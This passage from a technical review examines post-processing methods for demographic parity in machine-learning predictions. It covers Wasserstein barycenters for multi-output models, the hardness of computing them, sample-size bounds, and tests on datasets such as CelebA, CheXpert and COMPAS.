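Zuo and colleagues multiply one layer's weight matrix by a second matrix, built from the difference between the two groups' average inputs to that layer. The squared singular values of the product add up to the squared gap between the groups' average outputs, apart from a tiny term. They shrink the singular values to reduce this gap, then multiply by the inverse of the second matrix to get the edited weights. A similar step reduces differences in the groups' variances and correlations. In the tests, they edited the second-to-last layer of a five-layer network and then retrained the last layer to recover accuracy.

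The edited network doesn't need the person's group or any stored predictions. But the method requires access to the network's weights and handles only two groups. Equal means, variances and correlations guarantee parity only if the layer's inputs are Gaussian in each group.

The table gives the squared error followed by the KS distance. As mentioned earlier, the sorting and histogram methods had to use guessed groups.

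| Method | Law school grades | COMPAS reoffending data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.055 / 0.376 | 0.185 / 0.256 |
| Sorting algorithm from 2020 | 0.061 / 0.267 | 0.403 / 0.271 |
| Histogram method | 0.062 / 0.258 | 0.227 / 0.156 |
| Singular value method | 0.088 / 0.235 | 0.214 / 0.130 |

On COMPAS, the singular value method was the fairest and most accurate of the three corrections. Zuo and colleagues describe its trade-off on the law data as similar to the others', which overstates its performance. It raised the error by 0.033, compared with 0.006 for sorting, and still left more than 60% of the original KS distance. A weaker setting matched the sorting algorithm's KS distance of 0.267 but had an error of 0.070.

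Their printed formula for the 2020 method omits the term for the person's own group. In the salary example, it would give the member of B at 15 a salary of 0.6 × 30 = 18 and the member of A at 30 a salary of 0.4 × 15 = 6, when both should get 24. A's salaries would run from 4 to 8 and B's from 12 to 24, so the KS distance would still be 1.

Their code may well have been correct, at least for the law data. When two groups have similar averages, the printed formula cuts the overall average prediction by at least about half. With typical law student grades, this would have produced a far larger error than the 0.061 they measured.

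## 2020 to 2026: models with several outputs

A college might use a model to predict both the chance that an applicant will accept an offer and the chance that they will complete the degree. The model then returns a vector for each applicant. Demographic parity requires these vectors to have the same joint distribution in every group, so the groups must match in how the two outputs vary together as well as in the distribution of each output.

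The theorem behind the 2020 regression method extends to vectors, but the formula that made the method easy to use does not, because it depends on ranking people and vectors have no single order.

### Correcting each output separately

An obvious shortcut is to apply the one-output formula to each output in turn. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier essentially did this in *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023), for models that combine regression with yes-or-no classification. Li and colleagues use college admissions to show how it can fail. In a simplified version of their example, every prediction is 0 or 1:

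| | Group 1 (accept offer, complete degree) | Group 2 (accept offer, complete degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the group | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Other half | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Each output is 1 for half of each group, so each is already fair and the formula changes neither. But if the college admits only applicants for whom both outputs are 1, it admits half of group 1 and nobody from group 2.

Adding the outputs has a similar effect. The sum is 0 or 2 in group 1 and always 1 in group 2, so any cutoff between 1 and 2 excludes group 2 entirely. By a standard theorem of probability, two groups have the same joint distribution exactly when every weighted sum of the outputs has the same distribution in both. Joint parity therefore ensures that both groups pass at the same rate for any weights and any cutoff. This is useful in admissions because the weights may vary with the college, major and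 year, as Li and colleagues point out.

If the outputs have continuous distributions, correcting them separately gives joint parity exactly when people's ranks on the different outputs are related in the same way in every group. Separate correction is then also the best fair correction, because no joint correction can change the predictions less in total. If each output feeds its own decision and the combination of decisions doesn't matter, parity for each output may be enough.

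### What the theorem still gives

Li and colleagues assume that the model's output vectors have a density and finite variance in each group. They look for the group-aware predictor with demographic parity that has the lowest average squared distance from the original vectors, summed over outputs. They prove that this predictor moves each group's vectors to the W2 barycenter by the optimal transport map. The proof follows the 2020 argument, and the rule for partial parity also carries over.

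The four-point example has no densities, and it shows what can happen without them. Every point in group 1 is at distance 1 from every point in group 2, so all couplings cost the same. If the groups have equal weight, averaging the matched points gives a barycenter, and the two ways of matching them give two different ones:

- Matching (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 1) with (1, 0) puts half of the mass at (0, ½) and half at (1, ½).
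- Matching (0, 0) with (1, 0) and (1, 1) with (0, 1) puts half of the mass at (½, 0) and half at (½, 1).

Both add 0.25 to the squared error, as does any mixture of the two, but their consequences for the college are very different. The first keeps the prediction about accepting the offer and predicts a 50% chance of completing the degree for everyone, while the second does the reverse.

The W2 barycenter is always unique with one output, even when predictions tie. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* notes that, with several outputs, it is unique if at least one group's distribution puts no mass on "small sets", such as single points or, in a plane, curves. Any distribution with a density meets this condition.

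The correction also depends on the units of the outputs, which it would not do if there were only one. Suppose the college decides that completing the degree is more important and doubles the scale of that output. The second matching now has a quarter of the first's squared distance, so the barycenter is unique and keeps the prediction about the degree. The developer therefore has to decide how much an error in each output counts, and that choice can determine which predictions remain informative.

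### Why there is no rank formula

Uncrossing one pair at a time leads to the matching with the smallest total squared distance on a line, but this procedure can get stuck in a plane. Suppose three people's predictions are evenly spaced around a circle, and three destinations lie on the same circle, each 80 degrees further round than one of the predictions. Sending everyone 80 degrees forward gives a smaller total squared distance than any matching that swaps two of those destinations. Sending everyone 40 degrees back instead would reduce the total by more than two thirds, but finding that matching requires reassigning all three people at once.

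A CDF for vectors gives the share of a group whose outputs are all at most the given values, but it has no inverse that could serve as a quantile function. For example, if a group's vectors are spread evenly over the unit square, (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2) both have a CDF value of 0.1, so 0.1 doesn't identify a single vector.

Sorting can still achieve parity when the outputs are continuous. We rank people within their group on the first output, then rank those in the group with the same first output on the second. The pair of ranks has the same distribution in every group, so any prediction based only on that pair satisfies parity. But the result can depend on which output comes first, and this method usually changes the predictions more than necessary. It also requires enough people at each value of the first output to rank them on the second.

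### How hard the barycenter is to compute

Le Gouic and colleagues describe the one-output barycenter through a coupling of all the groups at once. Each draw from the coupling contains one prediction from every group, and their weighted average is a point of the barycenter. For single-number predictions, the best coupling always matches predictions of equal rank. For vectors, a linear program can search for the best coupling, with one variable for every way of choosing one person from each group. With 1,000 people per group, two groups require a million variables and four require a trillion.

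Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2021), in *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute*, prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can in general compute the barycenter in time polynomial in the number of groups, the number of points per group and the dimension. Under a slightly stronger assumption, they also rule out efficient approximation to arbitrary accuracy, even by randomized algorithms.

Their proof uses the problem of finding a clique, a set of points in a network that are all directly connected to each other. They make one copy of the network's points for each group, and code each point as a list of zeros and ones that records its connections. Two connected points share a 1, which brings their codes closer together. Choosing one point from each group so that the choices lie as close together as possible then shows whether the network has a clique with as many points as there are groups.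 An efficient way to compute barycenters would make this choice easy, and so would solve the clique problem, which is known to be hard.

The result is narrower than the title suggests, because the construction needs many groups and at least one dimension for every connection in the network. If the number of groups is fixed, the linear program has polynomial size. If the dimension is fixed, *Wasserstein barycenters can be computed in polynomial time in fixed dimension* (Altschuler and Boix-Adserà, 2020) gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm uses the geometry of the points to avoid listing all the combinations, and it returns a barycenter with few points, at most 3,997 for four groups of 1,000 people.

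The algorithm's running time is about (nk)^d times a polynomial, for k groups of n people and d outputs. With four groups of 1,000, (nk)^d is 16 million for two outputs and about 10^36 for ten. The computation becomes hard when there are both several groups and many outputs. The hardness result doesn't prevent making two groups fair, because that requires only one ordinary transport problem.

Another approach projects the output vectors onto one direction at a time, so that sorting can be used again. Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2024), in *Towards Marginal Fairness Sliced Wasserstein Barycenter*, build on the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects two distributions onto many random directions and averages the resulting one-dimensional distances. The time for each direction grows like n log n. Unlike the output-by-output correction, this distance detects the problem in the four-point example,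 because the groups differ along the diagonal. But "marginal fairness" in the title means that the barycenter is about equally far from all the input distributions, which is different from demographic parity. The sliced barycenter also generally differs from the W2 barycenter, so moving predictions to it does not guarantee the smallest change.

### How many people the correction needs

Estimating a distribution of vectors takes many more people than estimating a CDF. Li and colleagues use a general bound on the squared W2 distance between a sample and the population it came from. With up to three outputs, the bound requires about four times as many people to halve this distance. With more than four outputs, it requires about 2^(d/2) times as many:

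| Outputs | Increase in sample size needed to halve the squared distance |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4 times |
| 5 | about 6 times |
| 10 | 32 times |
| 128 | about 2 × 10^19 times |

These are worst-case rates. Real vectors often lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, and then fewer people are needed. Moving vectors to class labels avoids most of this growth.

### An approximate barycenter

Li and colleagues give a practical method for vectors, first posted in 2024. It works on a sample of people from each group:

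1. For every pair of groups, compute the optimal transport between their samples of output vectors. Four groups require six such computations.
2. For each person, find their average destination in every other group. Take the weighted average of these destinations and the person's own vector, using the groups' shares as weights.
3. Pool the resulting points from all groups. This is the approximate barycenter.
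4. Compute the optimal transport from each group to the approximate barycenter, and move people accordingly. If the transport splits someone's mass, choose their destination at random.
5. For partial parity, mix the result with the original vector.
6. For a new person, average the corrected vectors of people in the same group, giving more weight to those whose original vectors were similar.

With two samples of equal size, matched one to one, step 3 already gives an exact barycenter. With three groups, person a in A may be matched with b in B and c in C, while b is matched with someone other than c in C. People who are matched with each other then get different averages, so the second round of transport is necessary.

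The construction in steps 1 to 3 comes from Johannes von Lindheim, who proved that its weighted sum of squared W2 distances is at most twice the minimum. In the four-point example, a solver might split each person's mass equally between their two possible destinations. The approximate barycenter then has four points, such as (¼, ¼), and the correction adds 0.375 to the squared error instead of the minimum of 0.25. An older method with the same guarantee restricts the barycenter to points in the samples. In this example it adds 0.5, twice the minimum.

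A poor approximation makes the predictions less accurate but doesn't make them unfair, because moving every group to any common distribution achieves parity within the sample.

### The weak point is the new person

Step 6 has no such guarantee. Its weights depend on a bandwidth h, which sets how quickly a person's influence fades with distance. The bound on the remaining unfairness has two terms for each group, which up to constants are

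n² exp(−1/h²) and D/h⁴,

where n is the number of people sampled from the group and D is the squared W2 distance between the sample and the population. A smaller h reduces the first term but increases the second. Li and colleagues tried bandwidths from 0.02 to 1, and going from 1 to 0.02 multiplies the second term by 6.25 million. They write that a smaller h is better in theory and in practice, until numerical problems appear. The theory supports this only for the first term.

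Ignoring constants, keeping the second term below 1 requires more than h^(−2d) people per group, where h is the bandwidth and d is the number of outputs. For ten outputs and a bandwidth of 0.5, that is about a million people per group.

The first term is also a problem because its constant depends on the distance between the two most similar vectors in the sample. This distance shrinks as the sample grows, so h would have to shrink too. And the proof applies a duality theorem for W1 as if it bounded W2. The argument can be repaired for outputs in a bounded range, but it then gives a weaker bound, whose second term is √D/h².

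A very large bandwidth gives everyone nearly the same vector, the average of the barycenter. Such predictions are fair but useless, so low unfairness on new people is only a good result if the predictions remain accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the method converges as the sample grows.

### Tests on images and customers

The tests covered models that predicted labels and models that produced representations, which are long vectors that summarise an image for later tasks.

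| Dataset | Output vector | Groups | Training sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, celebrity photos | probabilities of 10 attributes, or a representation of 128 numbers | 4, by gender and age | about 8,100 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | probabilities of 5 diseases | 4, by gender and age | about 11,200 |
| Customer, marketing data | probabilities of customer categories | 4, by gender and marital status | 8,068 |
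| UTKFace, face photos | a representation of 512 numbers | 5, by race | about 19,000 |

For CelebA and CheXpert, Li and colleagues used 5% of the original training data because transport between large samples takes too much computation. A coupling between two CelebA groups of average size has about 4 million entries with this subset and would have 1.7 billion with the full data.

They repeated each test five times and reported the results as curves. In the label tests on CelebA and CheXpert, they compared their method with alternatives that included the method of Hu and colleagues and several that train a new model or a new final layer. Their method left much less unfairness than the alternatives at the same accuracy, and on CheXpert it lost almost no accuracy. Some of the trained alternatives reached low unfairness, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

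The joint correction differed most clearly from output-by-output correction when the outputs were representations. In two-dimensional plots of the vectors, the groups remained visibly separate after Hu and colleagues' output-by-output correction and overlapped much more after the joint correction. The measured unfairness agreed with the plots. Correcting each number separately did not improve joint parity, as one would expect if the groups differ mainly in how the numbers combine.

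These results are encouraging, but the theory can't explain them. The CelebA sample averaged about 2,000 people per group, far fewer than the million that the bound would require for ten outputs at a bandwidth of 0.5. For vectors of 128 or 512 numbers, the bound is uninformative. Either the vectors have a much simpler structure than the worst case, or the smoothing is removing differences between people as well as between groups. The accuracy on later tasks suggests that a good deal of information survived.

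The Customer result needs a different explanation, because there the method balanced accuracy and fairness better than the transport to class labels by Xian and colleagues, even though the test measured only parity of labels. This would be impossible with exact class probabilities and unlimited data, because joint parity implies parity of labels, and the transport to class labels achieves parity of labels with the fewest errors. The advantage must therefore come from errors in the model's probabilities or from the limited sample. Li and colleagues say that joint parity may reduce accuracy more than necessary when an application requires only fair labels.

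### New barycenter solvers

The two recent barycenter solvers mentioned earlier can handle larger samples. Their fairness tests involve repairing the input data and then training a new model, so they are only indirect evidence about post-processing.

The first, from October 2025, is *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*. Its method starts with a cloud of random points and moves it towards the barycenter in small steps. At each step, it draws a small batch of people from every group, computes the transport between the cloud and each batch, and moves the points in the direction that reduces the total cost. Using batches made it 2 to 50 times as fast as a standard solver that uses everyone at once.

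On the US crime data, repairing the features in this way reduced the difference between the groups' average predictions from 0.212 to zero (to four decimal places), but the mean squared error doubled, from 0.018 to 0.037. One of the neural solvers in the comparison kept the error at 0.018 but reduced the difference only to 0.211.

Another version of the method moves the recorded outcomes along with the features. It had the best average rank over all the fairness tests, 3.14, but the others were close behind, at 3.36 to 3.64. On the Adult income data, with groups defined by gender and race, its accuracy was 84.8%, against 80.8% without repair. I don't conclude that fairness improved accuracy, because the altered outcomes may be easier to predict.

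The second method, from *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (September 2026), trains a neural network to give a direction of movement at every point, so that following the directions carries each group to the barycenter. The network takes the groups' weights as an input, so a company could switch from population shares to equal weights without retraining it.

The fairness test used equal weights and a logistic regression trained on the repaired data. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the rate of positive predictions in the other groups divided by the rate in the favoured group.

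| Dataset | No repair | Flow matching | Standard solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 groups | 80.8% / 0.51 | 79.7% / 1.01 | 78.8% / 1.02 |
| COMPAS, 2 groups | 69.2% / 0.66 | 67.6% / 1.02 | 67.0% / 1.01 |
| Credit default, 2 groups | 80.8% / 0.97 | 80.8% / 0.99 | 80.0% / 1.00 |
| NLSY, 4 groups | 83.7% / 0.84 | 82.4% / 1.00 | 81.3% / 0.96 |

Flow matching brought the ratios about as close to 1 as the standard solver did, and lost less accuracy on all four datasets. The comparison somewhat favors flow matching, because the table shows only the variant, out of six, that best balanced fairness and accuracy. On Adult, the ratio also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17. For NLSY, the ratio is an average over three groups, so one group's disadvantage could cancel another's advantage.

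A network trained with flow matching can map data from people who were not in the sample, which may be its most useful feature for post-processing. It could replace kernel smoothing, the least reliable step in the method of Li and colleagues. But the network computes an approximate barycenter from small batches, with an added entropy term, and it was not applied to a model's outputs in the fairness test.
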